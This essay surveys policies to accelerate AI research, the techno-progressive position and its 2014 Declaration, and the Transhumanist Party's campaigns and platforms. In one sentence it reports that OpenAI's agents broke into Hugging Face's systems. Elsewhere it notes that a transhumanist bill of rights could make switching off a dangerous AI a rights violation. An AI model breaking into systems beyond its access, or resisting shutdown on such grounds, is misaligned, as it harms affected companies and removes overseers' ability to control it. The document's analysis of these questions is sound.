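# Accelerating AI research as a political platform, and the techno-progressive position behind it

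## What it means to accelerate AI research by public policy

As a political aim, accelerating artificial intelligence (AI) means using public policy to speed up AI research or the building and use of AI systems. The governments of the United States, Britain and Japan each pursue a version of this aim, as do some small parties and online movements. Supporters expect acceleration to bring medical cures, economic growth and an advantage over rival countries. Critics fear that companies will learn to build powerful AI before they know how to control it, which could cause a catastrophe. Techno-progressives, who set out their view in a 2014 declaration, also want fast technical progress, provided that democratic governments regulate it for safety and make its benefits available to everyone.

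Private companies do most of the work on the strongest AI systems, and they are in a hurry even without a push from the state. If AI improves after a government announces an AI programme, the government has not necessarily accelerated anything. Its contribution is the difference between what happened and what the companies would have done anyway, which nobody can observe directly.

### Three meanings of "accelerating AI"

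Politicians use the phrase "accelerating AI research" to mean at least three things. It can mean speeding up research on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) so that the next, more capable model arrives sooner. It can mean faster construction of data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run their models, and of the power supply they need. Or it can mean getting firms, hospitals, schools and ministries to adopt existing AI faster.

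A policy can serve one of these aims without advancing the others. A health service that buys an existing model to draft doctors' letters speeds up adoption, but the next frontier model arrives no sooner. A region that waives planning rules for a data centre may get a building that runs foreign models for foreign customers, with few permanent jobs and no researchers. Frontier research can also advance before the public can use the results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, finished training between July and October 2026 and used internally without releasing them.

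The three are still connected. Revenue from customers pays for the next round of training, and the owner of a data centre can switch its chips from serving customers to research. The three also compete for chips, because a chip that is serving customers is not available for experiments.

### How fast AI is already moving

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into a single scale. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, its arbitrary units are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for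 models without that training. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 166. But a single score hides considerable variation across skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering alone.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress in hours of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR hires skilled professionals to complete most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. This measures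 how hard a task the model can complete, not how long it can work unattended. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the 50% time horizon from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few harder ones to set a firm upper limit. METR called any measurement over 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

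*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

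AI models do less well on real work than benchmarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's chart shows four hours at the same success rate for a model of early 2026. Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Performance inside the companies is nevertheless improving. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 23%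 of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. Policy would therefore be speeding up a field that is already moving quickly, though the measures disagree on how quickly.

### The levers

Companies need chips, electricity and skilled people to build better models, and they need the law to let them sell those models. A policy speeds up AI research to the extent that it makes whichever of these is scarce easier to get. A university grant, for example, does little for a company that is waiting for a grid connection.

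Research funding is the oldest way for governments to accelerate AI research. Grants pay university groups to try ideas too far from a product to interest a company, and the groups train students whom companies later hire. The effect takes years, and because academics publish their work, the grants speed up foreign laboratories as well. But grants let a government choose which research to accelerate, since it can fund only work on reliability, for example, or only drug discovery.

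A government can provide public computing power by buying or renting AI chips and allocating time on them to universities and start-ups that could not pay market rates. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of this kind in January 2024. Such programs let more people, including safety researchers, study and adapt models. They advance the frontier of AI only if the public machines rival those of the largest companies, which requires a very large budget.

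The largest companies often have to wait for electricity. A big data centre can draw as much power as a city, and it needs planning consent, environmental review and a grid connection before it opens. Governments can shorten the wait by setting deadlines for reviews, creating zones where consent is almost automatic, or letting operators build their own generators. These measures speed up construction, but their effect on research is indirect because the data centre's owner decides how to use the chips.

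Immigration rules can change the speed of research within months, because a trained researcher starts work on arrival. Much of the gain is a transfer from the country of origin, where research slows down, so the worldwide gain is smaller than the receiving country's. Governments sometimes set immigration rules that work against their stated aims. In July 2025 the US administration published a plan for winning the AI race, and in September it put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, a main route by which American technology companies hire foreign engineers. Immigration rules may also be losing some of their effect on research speed as AI takes over part of the work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

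Lighter regulation reduces the tests, reports, licences and exposure to lawsuits that a company faces when it releases a trained model. Few laws govern what a company may do inside its own laboratory, so deregulation mostly speeds up release and adoption. It can also slow adoption if banks or hospitals hold back from products that no independent party has checked.

Pre-emption is an American variant, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. A company then follows one set of rules instead of up to fifty. If the federal government overrides the states without setting its own standard, the effect is simply deregulation, which is why pre-emption has become one of the main fights in American AI politics.

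Export controls differ from the other levers because they slow a rival down. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Such controls can leave more chips for buyers at home, but they cost chipmakers revenue and give the rival a reason to build its own chip industry. The benefit is a lead over the rival, which can be measured roughly. On the ECI, the strongest Chinese model of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157, between the scores of OpenAI's best models of that February and March, which puts it four or five months behind. The scores don't show how much of that gap comes from the chip controls and how much from money or talent.

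### Capabilities, safety and two kinds of harm

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, for example by finding ways to detect when a model is hiding what it does. Some work does both. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and companies later used the method to turn text predictors into chatbots that millions of people pay for.

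The distinction between safety and capabilities research still matters for policy. Researchers and chips used for one are not available for the other, and the case for speed is much stronger if safety work speeds up too. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But capabilities also grew over those months, so we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether safety is keeping up.

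The everyday harms of AI, such as a recruiting program that marks down women, an illustrator's lost income or a fraud committed with a cloned voice, resemble harms that courts, regulators and welfare systems already handle. They can be serious and affect a great many people, but they happen case by case and leave evidence, and a society can compensate the victims and change the rules afterwards. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, for instance from a pathogen designed with AI's help or from AI systems that escape human control. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. After a disaster of that size there may be nobody able to correct the mistake, so people who take the risk seriously want evidence of safety beforehand. Sceptics reply that nobody has data on an event that has never happened, and that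 a government could justify almost any restriction by pointing to one.

Different kinds of acceleration also carry different harms. Job losses and biased decisions increase as more employers and agencies adopt AI. Catastrophic risk depends more on frontier research, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even with very few users. A government could in principle speed up adoption while slowing frontier research, accepting more everyday harm in exchange for less catastrophic risk.

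Faster frontier research has a further drawback if AI systems do part of the work. METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the worry that each model then arrives sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next.

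### Four positions on speed

Views on what a government should do about the pace of AI fall along a range, on which four points are worth marking.

- Acceleration without conditions: the government should clear away the rules and delays that hold AI companies back, and add no safety requirements for AI.
- Techno-progressivism: the government should fund and hasten AI research, regulate it for safety through democratic institutions, and make sure that everyone can share in the gains.
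- Selective acceleration: the government should steer money and talent towards technologies that protect people, so that these arrive before the dangerous ones.
- Slowing or pausing: the government should limit or halt the training of more capable frontier models, preferably by agreement with other countries, until developers can show that they are safe.

Techno-optimism, the view that technology developed mostly through free markets is the main source of human welfare, is near the unconditional end of this range. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and opposes most restraint on AI, is at that end. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a form of selective acceleration. It draws on differential technological development, the older idea that societies should try to change the order in which technologies arrive as well as how quickly they arrive.

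People at different points on the range often agree about how much good AI could do. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether safety research can keep up with capabilities, and whether a country that holds back would only let a less careful one take the lead. They also disagree about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Two people with the same values can want opposite policies if one expects AGI in three years and the other in thirty.

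A person's place on the range also doesn't follow from their occupation. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier laboratories to slow down while his company was speeding up. The Indian Express lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among his supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed.

Techno-progressivism is the hardest of the four to recognise, because a techno-progressive and an unconditional accelerationist may ask for the same grants, data centres and visas. They differ in the conditions they attach to that support. If a party promises both speed and safety, but none of its safety measures could delay or stop the release of a model, then its programme on safety amounts to unconditional acceleration, even if it also promises to share the gains.

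## The Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014

Four futurist groups drafted the Technoprogressive Declaration, the best-known statement of techno-progressivism, at a conference in Paris in November 2014. The declaration, about a page long, mentions artificial intelligence once, as a cause of unemployment, and does not call for faster AI research. It does set out the bargain that separates techno-progressives from unconditional accelerationists, in which democracies support technical progress and in return control it and spread its benefits.

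### Where the position came from

James Hughes, an American bioethicist and sociologist, had argued for something similar ten years earlier in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He was a transhumanist, someone who thinks people should be free to use technology to overcome limits of the body and mind such as disease and ageing. He opposed both conservatives such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who feared that biotechnology would damage human nature, and enthusiasts who wanted unrestricted human enhancement. He called his position "democratic transhumanism" and argued that the new technologies would improve lives if democracies controlled them. Hughes took most of his cases from medicine and biology, including cloning, gene patents and sex selection, and ended the book with a political programme that included healthcare and a basic income for everyone.

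In the same year Hughes and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small think tank. One of its fellows, Dale Carrico, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley, complained in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004) that the labels "transhumanist" and "luddite" explained very little, because a person's view of embryo screening does not predict their view of automation or AI. He proposed "tech-progressive" and "bioconservative" as names for two looser tendencies, and expected many people to be drawn to both. He defined tech-progressives as people who actively support technological development and believe it can free people when accountable democratic authorities ensure that everyone affected shares the costs, risks and benefits fairly. EBSCO's *Techno-progressivism*, an encyclopaedia entry, traces the outlook to the 1990s and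 the spread of the home internet.

In *Technorealism and Technoprogressivism* (2005), on his blog Amor Mundi, Carrico placed technoprogressivism "beyond" love and fear of technology and denied that it lay between them. A position between them would be a compromise about how much technology to have, whereas Carrico wanted people to argue about who makes decisions about technology and who benefits from it. Hughes, in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, later described the Declaration as lying between right-wing futurists and left-wing Luddites, which is closer to the compromise Carrico had rejected.

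By 2014 Hughes was also worried about his own movement. According to its summary, his Paris talk *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014) would offer a strategy for allying with other progressives and opposing the dominance of "billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" among transhumanists. (Neoreactionaries are writers who reject democracy and equality.) He drafted the Declaration with the French transhumanist association Technoprog, Amon Twyman of the group Zero State, and David Wood of the London Futurists. He published it on 22 November and invited others to sign.

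By the following January, IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) listed seven organisations and more than fifty individuals as signatories. The individuals included the sociologist Steve Fuller and Natasha Vita-More, chair of the transhumanist association Humanity+. All seven organisations were transhumanist or futurist groups. No workers' organisations, disability groups or reproductive rights campaigners had signed, although the drafters had addressed their appeal for solidarity to them. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, an online journal, reposted the text and published short comments by Alexandra Argamakova of the Russian Academy of Sciences and Elisa Vecchione of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine.

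### What the drafters asked for

The Technoprogressive Declaration describes the world as "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and says new technologies could make it much better or much worse. Its core commitment is that people need both technological progress and democracy to free themselves from their constraints. It warns futurists that technology in an unequal society could deepen inequality and add to catastrophic risk, and it tells campaigners for social justice that they often ignore what technology could do for their causes.

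The Technoprogressive Declaration therefore sets the condition that societies should regulate technologies well and make them accessible to everyone. It doesn't specify who should regulate them, or what a regulator should do when the evidence about a danger is unclear. It is more specific about medicine, where it calls for regulators to approve drugs and devices faster.

The Declaration asks for more research in only one field, ageing. It calls for "dramatically expanded governmental research into anti-aging therapies" and universal access to each therapy as it becomes available. It also denies any difference between treating an illness and enhancing a healthy person. This matters in practice because drug regulators approve treatments for particular diseases and do not generally count ageing as one. On medicine, the Declaration is therefore accelerationist, although it asks for public funding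 and provision.

In its passage on work, the declaration predicts that AI and robotics will increasingly destroy more jobs than they create while people live longer, and concludes that everyone should have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education. Many economists doubt the prediction, since earlier waves of automation created new occupations as well as destroying old ones. But the declaration also holds that nobody should have to toil for a living, which would justify a guaranteed income even at full employment, provided the economy could pay for it.

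The declaration also calls on techno-progressives to join the movements working to reduce existential risks, warn them about threats they do not yet take seriously, and suggest technologies that could help. It calls for countries to cooperate on these risks as well. It does not name AI as one of the threats, although Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI, a few months before.

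A signatory could want ageing research to go faster and frontier AI research to go slower without contradicting the declaration, because supporting "technological progress" in general does not commit anyone to a particular pace for each technology.

### The argument and its weakest step

The drafters leave part of their reasoning unstated. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. New technologies can free people from disease, early death and compulsory work to a degree that political reform alone cannot.
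2. Without regulation and wide access, the same technologies will increase inequality and the risk of catastrophe.
3. Democratic states can regulate the technologies, and give everyone access to them, about as fast as they arrive.
4. So democracies should promote technological progress while regulating it and sharing out the gains.

The text contains the first two premises, at least in outline, but not the third, on which the conclusion depends. If regulation and access lag far behind, a government that promotes progress will cause the harms described in the second premise.

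The record on access is mixed. Effective combination therapy for HIV arrived in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that treatment reached about 400,000 of the six million people in developing countries who needed it. Cheap generic drugs and public programmes later closed much of the gap, but millions of people had died by then. Chatbots spread much faster because companies gave away a basic version. But a free account doesn't include a share of the profits or a say in what the company builds next, both of which techno-progressives want.

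Regulation has had more trouble keeping up. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those rules first applied in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. In that time, METR's time horizons for the best models had grown many times over.

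Some of the lag comes from a lack of political will. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force reports being one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety. The main purpose of the EU's AI Continent Action Plan is plainly competitiveness, as Resilience (2025), an environmentalist site, complains. The site overstates its case when it says the plan no longer mentions the AI Act's safeguards, since the plan includes a help desk for companies that have to comply with the Act. A government that has promised voters fast AI has a reason to be lenient with the companies supplying it, so promoting progress can itself weaken regulation.

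IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* defines technoprogressivism as the view that innovations free people when society regulates them for safety and efficacy "and then" makes them available to all. This order works fairly well for drugs, because an unapproved drug in a laboratory can harm few people. But a developer can use a frontier model internally before selling it, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a check at the point of sale would come too late for any danger arising from that use.

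The lag matters less when a society can repair the harm afterwards. The argument is therefore strongest for medicine and reasonably sound for automation, where a late basic income is still worth having. It is weakest for frontier AI, particularly for people who take existential risk as seriously as the drafters say they do.

A techno-progressive can repair the argument by making its third premise conditional, so that governments promote a technology only as fast as they can regulate it. The techno-progressive then has to support slowing down whenever regulators fall behind. Carrico had already seen this difficulty in a 2007 essay for IEET, where he called technical and social progress equally indispensable, then asked whether one of them should take priority in particular circumstances. The Declaration's drafters did not take up the question.

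### Hughes's agenda after the 2024 election

Hughes updated the programme in *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, an undated post on IEET's Substack. He wrote it after the US election of November 2024. It treats Elon Musk and Donald Trump as allies of each other, which suggests he wrote it before their public split in June 2025. IEET's list of posts from April to early July 2025 does not include it, so he probably published it between January and March 2025.

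Hughes was developing the agenda with the political consultant Eli Zupnick. It combines redistributive social democracy, including antitrust action, progressive taxes and universal public services, with two other aims. Hughes wants politicians to treat emerging technologies as current issues, and he wants the state to build big projects again. He takes the last idea from the "abundance Democrats" around the journalist Ezra Klein, who argue that well-meant rules have stopped Democratic states from building enough housing and railways. Hughes cites California's high-speed rail project and adds his own argument that voters who watch democracies fail to build will turn to strongmen.

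Hughes argues that companies built large language models on the collective labour of billions of people, who deserve a say in how the models work and a dividend from the profits. He rejects "the laissez-faire accelerationism suddenly en vogue" and calls the EU's rules "a good start". He would also experiment with public ownership of the most powerful models, or with regulating them as utilities, much as regulators control the prices of private electricity companies and require them to serve everybody. By May 2026, according to IEET (2026), he was also proposing "universal basic compute", which would widen access to AI by guaranteeing people computing power.

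Yet under science funding he lists AGI among half a dozen "moonshot opportunities", along with reversing ageing, exploring space and the Green New Deal. He doesn't define AGI or explain what a public AGI programme would have to prove before it went further.

The two parts are compatible up to a point. Hughes objects to laissez-faire because it leaves control in private hands, which a public programme would not do. Such a programme could publish its safety results and stop after a bad one without answering to shareholders. By endorsing the EU's rules, he also accepts a power to halt products, since the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. He therefore wants more than a share of the proceeds, which distinguishes his agenda from unconditional acceleration.

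But public ownership doesn't make a system easier to control, even though it changes who controls it and who profits from it. Hughes proposes public experiments rather than a state monopoly, so unless the state also restrains private laboratories, a public programme is one more competitor in the race. Governments also regulate their own projects badly. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. The dividend would add to the problem, because a government that pays its citizens out of AI profits loses money when it orders a model off the market. The moonshot is compatible with strong governance if an independent regulator can stop it, but Hughes's post does not provide for one.

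Hughes's borrowing from the abundance Democrats raises a similar difficulty. A state that cuts permitting delays for railways could use the same methods for data centres. Some on the left distrust the abundance movement altogether. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) describes *Abundance*, the 2025 book by Klein and Derek Thompson, as an attempt to reconcile progressives with Silicon Valley. Current Affairs calls the book's framework a disaster for the Democrats, though it accepts Klein's defence that he wants a more powerful state. The libertarian writer Postrel (2025), in *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism*, classes Klein and Thompson as technocrats. Hughes can answer the left-wing critics by pointing to the antitrust and tax policies he combines with abundance, but he still needs a rule for deciding which regulations to streamline and which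 to strengthen. One possible rule would streamline regulation where harm is easier to reverse, as in housing and rail, and strengthen it where harm is harder to reverse, as in frontier AI.

### The libertarian objection

The Extropians, who helped start the modern transhumanist movement in America around 1990, were mostly libertarians. Libertarian transhumanists reject both parts of the Declaration's condition, regulation and guaranteed access. They argue that regulation delays treatments that would have saved lives, and that regulators don't see the people who die waiting. They expect markets to provide access. Mobile phones, for example, began as luxuries for the rich and reached most of the world's poor without any universal entitlement.

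In *Technoprogressivism Under Trump* (2016), Hughes gives a mainly political answer. He argues that libertarian futurists have damaged their own cause by feeding the widespread suspicion that technological progress benefits only the rich and powerful. He also disputes that they speak for people who like technology, since his own research found at least as many social democrats as libertarians in that group. In his later agenda, he adds that strong innovation has always depended on government, through education, basic science and industrial policy.

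The Declaration had already conceded part of the libertarian case by calling for faster drug approval. The phone example is less persuasive, because phones became cheap when many firms competed to make them, whereas patents kept HIV drugs expensive until generic manufacturers and governments intervened. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Even if the market argument is right about access, it does not address catastrophic risk, because making a dangerous product cheaper does not make it safer.

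### Objections from the left

Carrico himself became one of the sharpest critics. On Amor Mundi (2015) he argued that transhumanists of all political views treat "technology" as a single thing that advances on its own, which hides the choices behind it and helps to justify whoever already holds power. Techno-progressives reply that they want the public to make those choices, and Hughes's proposals for public ownership support this. But the AGI moonshot is open to Carrico's objection. Private laboratories chose AGI as their own goal, and a government that adopts it has not asked whether the public would rather pay for something else, such as narrower systems for medicine.

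The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack a broader bundle of futurist ideas, including transhumanism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. They trace these ideas back to eugenics and blame them for the race to build AGI. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an essay that treats the attack as a conspiracy theory and defends a left-wing futurism against it. They later discussed their objections to the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The existence of left-wing transhumanists shows that people with opposed politics hold ideas in the bundle, but those ideas could still have influenced the companies building AGI.

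Other left-wing critics care less about intellectual history than about electricity bills, water and the power of a few rich men. In 2016 Hughes dismissed the "Luddite Left" as offering a flawed and uninspiring vision of the future. But when RTF, a futurist podcast that had signed the Declaration, interviewed him, it described the American left's suspicion of technology as "sometimes-justified".

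Techno-progressives have had to take a position on data centres. In April 2026 Technoprogressive Hub, a podcast that Hughes hosts, discussed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to restrict the construction of data centres. The episode summary describes opposing AI as "Luddite, not technoprogressive", but also says that techno-progressives may have to accept "some Luddite positioning" to win the left's support for AI safety and regulation. Hughes and his colleagues would rather turn the dispute into a demand for a greener and more modern electricity grid. Such a grid would address the complaint about power supply, but it would not slow frontier research and might speed it up, because the largest companies are short of electricity.

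Two weeks later the same podcast named three American politicians with techno-progressive proposals, including the California congressman Ro Khanna, and said OpenAI was now promoting a basic income and other techno-progressive policies. Sharing the gains is easier for a company to accept than regulation, because it can promise a dividend from future profits without letting a regulator stop a release.

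Techno-progressives have not agreed on how fast AI should advance. About 160 people attended *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, a conference that IEET and the London Futurists held in London in September 2026. The programme included a talk on defeating ageing while safeguarding AGI. It also included a talk by Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK on how she gave up plans for a research career to become an extinction-risk activist. PauseAI UK campaigns to halt frontier AI development. The organisers chose as their emblem a spiral crossed by "verification gates", to suggest that society should allow greater capability only after scrutiny.

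## The Transhumanist Party's campaigns

Techno-progressives have mostly written declarations and held conferences, but Zoltan Istvan, a former National Geographic journalist, took a related programme to American voters. He founded the Transhumanist Party on 7 October 2014, six weeks before Hughes published the Technoprogressive Declaration, and ran as its candidate for president in 2016. He promised faster science and longer lives, and his platform also included a plank on the dangers of AI.

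Istvan ran to popularise science and press for more research funding, not to win, according to *AI for President* (2016), a post from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado. In late 2015 he crossed the country in a bus shaped like a coffin, with journalists on board, and delivered a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the US Capitol. He spoke at the World Bank and was covered by the BBC and many other outlets. Istvan estimates that tens of millions of people heard of the party. His name did not appear on any state's ballot, and officials in two states counted 95 write-in votes for him.

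### Istvan's platform

The platform had 20 points, ranging from the legalisation of all drugs to a "Transhumanist Olympics". None called for faster AI research in particular. Istvan wanted more money for science in general, and he treated advanced AI as something that would arrive anyway and bring danger and unemployment.

Point 3 called for "stronger government awareness and policies" against existential risk and listed AI first, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war. Istvan did not say what the policies should be, and he proposed no regulator, safety tests or budget for safety research.

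The Bill of Rights also combines enthusiasm and caution, but it is much firmer about the enthusiasm. Article 2 would forbid, "under penalty of law", any cultural or religious influence on policy that impedes life-extension science. Article 4 commits humans and "sentient artificial intelligences" to "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks, including rogue AI, but sets no penalty for neglecting them. Article 1 also entitles sentient AIs to an indefinite lifespan, so switching off a dangerous system might violate its rights. The bill has no test of sentience and no rule for resolving conflicts between articles.

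Points 5 and 12 concern work. Istvan expected robots and software to take most jobs within 25 to 30 years. He wanted a flat tax until then and no individual taxes afterward. He also wanted a basic income for every American, which could replace welfare and Social Security without enlarging the government. He did not say who would pay for it. Individual income tax supplied nearly half of federal revenue in 2016, and the platform does not include the obvious replacement, a tax on the owners of the robots. Without such a tax, the owners would keep most of the gains from automation.

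In point 20, Istvan proposed replacing the military-industrial complex with a "scientific and educational industrial complex" and spending the money on fighting cancer, heart disease and diabetes. This would have sped up medicine but might have slowed AI, because the Defense Department had been one of the main funders of American AI research since the 1960s. The sociologist Steve Fuller thought the party was too hostile to the department, which he saw as a possible ally on human enhancement and reducing existential risk.

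### The British manifesto and Goertzel's budget

British transhumanists started their own party in January 2015 and prepared a manifesto for that May's general election. IEET's *A transhumanist manifesto for the UK* (2015) reproduces a draft from 6 January, whose lead editor was David Wood of the London Futurists. The drafters planned to urge politicians during the campaign to support their policies.

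Their main demand was for "moonshot projects", ambitious programmes to exploit fast-moving technologies, including AI. The only project they described in any detail was on ageing. They wanted to give it 20% of the public research money then going to specific diseases. They also proposed new trials of a guaranteed income, modelled on a Canadian experiment of the 1970s.

On regulation, the drafters rejected the precautionary principle in favor of a "proactionary" one, under which regulators weigh the risks of a new technology against the risks of doing without it. Unlike the Technoprogressive Declaration, their draft named AGI, along with nanotechnology, as a possible threat to humanity's existence. It also went further than Istvan's platform by asking for binding treaties and for "significant resources" to work out how to make the outcomes good.

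The drafters believed that innovation could mitigate all these risks "once they are fully understood". But the proactionary principle discourages regulators from holding a technology back until they fully understand it. The two ideas conflict for AGI, because developers could build a dangerous system before anyone understood the danger well enough to prevent it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, produced the most detailed budget. In *Technoprogressive Political Platform for the USA* (2015), he proposed doubling the federal budget from about $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year, which he compared to Sweden's level of spending. Half of the new money would go to a national science and technology agency. He divided most of the agency's budget equally among seven fields, at $250 billion a year each. One of these fields combined AI with robotics and the enhancement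 of human intelligence. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

Goertzel argued that a technological singularity, a period of extremely rapid change driven by superhuman AI, was probably near, and that science would therefore matter more than anything else in the coming decades. He thought large corporations were steering science for their shareholders' benefit. He trusted governments more than corporations, thought them easier to reform, and credited publicly funded research with most fundamental breakthroughs. So he wanted the state to tax the companies and wealthy individuals who profit from public research and spend the money on fields that citizens helped choose.

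He was right that private companies would dominate AI. His claim about breakthroughs fits AI less well. University groups with public grants kept neural network research alive for decades, but in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Goertzel admitted that his figures were rough, as those for the basic income show. He allowed an extra $1 trillion a year to pay every citizen about $11,000, which would cost $3.3 trillion for some 300 million citizens. Existing welfare programmes would have to supply the other $2.3 trillion, but Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid together cost a little under $2 trillion in 2015, and Goertzel wanted the state to keep providing healthcare.

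His platform also included little about safety. He imagined young AGI systems learning human values in virtual worlds, and hoped that public direction would improve the odds of a good outcome. He did not propose giving anyone the power to stop an AGI project. He was working on AGI himself, so he was proposing an enormous increase in funding for his own field.

### The quarrel over the state

Goertzel thought transhumanism was too broad for a single political agenda, because its libertarians and left-wingers disagreed about basic income and guaranteed access to new technology. He described technoprogressivism as, roughly, the left wing of transhumanism.

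Istvan tried to appeal to both camps. He called his party centrist and proposed free education at every level alongside a flat tax and a smaller government. He also interviewed to be the running mate of Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate for president.

In October 2015 Amon Twyman, who had helped draft the Technoprogressive Declaration and by then led the UK party, published a post distancing his party from Istvan's campaign. The two men's programmes differed most over the role of the state, since the declaration required regulation and universal access and Istvan's platform guaranteed neither. Dissenters in America had little power over Istvan because the party's officers had nominated him without a primary.

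Istvan stepped down after the 2016 election, and under his successor, Gennady Stolyarov II, members gained a vote. They adopted 82 policy planks in 2017 and chose Johannon Ben Zion from nine candidates as their presidential nominee for 2020. In June 2020 Ben Zion left to seek the Reform Party's nomination, saying his techno-progressivism was incompatible with the Transhumanist Party. Giving members a vote had not settled the dispute. Transhumanists can agree on wanting longer lives, but a party that hopes to govern also has to decide who pays for life-extending treatments and who gets them.

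### The party's present position on AI

The Transhumanist Party now has three "Core Ideals": life extension, a politics based on reason and science, and efforts to reduce existential risks. It therefore gives more prominence to concern about catastrophe than it did under Istvan. But the third ideal is too general to settle whether the party would ever slow down frontier AI.

The party is more specific about the rights of AI systems. Version 3.0 of its Bill of Rights distinguishes seven levels of sentience and grants rights from the fifth level up, where a being is "lucid", or aware of its own awareness. This fills a gap in Istvan's version, but there is no agreed test for lucidity in machines. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can claim to be self-aware whether or not it is. Tom Ross, the party's nominee in 2024, made AI governance one of his themes and appointed an "AI campaign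 manager". He was not on the ballot in any state.

### What the votes measure

Each American state sets its own requirements for getting on the presidential ballot. In 2016 an independent candidate needed 275 signatures in Tennessee and about 178,000 in California. Many states also discard write-in votes for anyone who has not registered as a write-in candidate, so more people may have written in Istvan's name than the 95 whose votes were counted. His total mostly reflects the party's lack of money and volunteers, and doesn't measure how many voters would have chosen his programme if he had been on the ballot.

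The party's membership was also partly international. In July 2018 it had 1,000 members, of whom 296 could not vote in the United States. The *Constitution and Bylaws* of its Nevada affiliate, the Nevada Transhumanist Party, allows anyone who can reason and express a political opinion to become an allied member, whatever their age or nationality.

Istvan's later campaigns give a little more evidence, since he ran under three other labels.

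| Election | Label | On the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2016 | Transhumanist | No state | 95 write-in votes |
| Governor of California, 2018 primary | Libertarian | Yes | 14,462 votes, 15th place |
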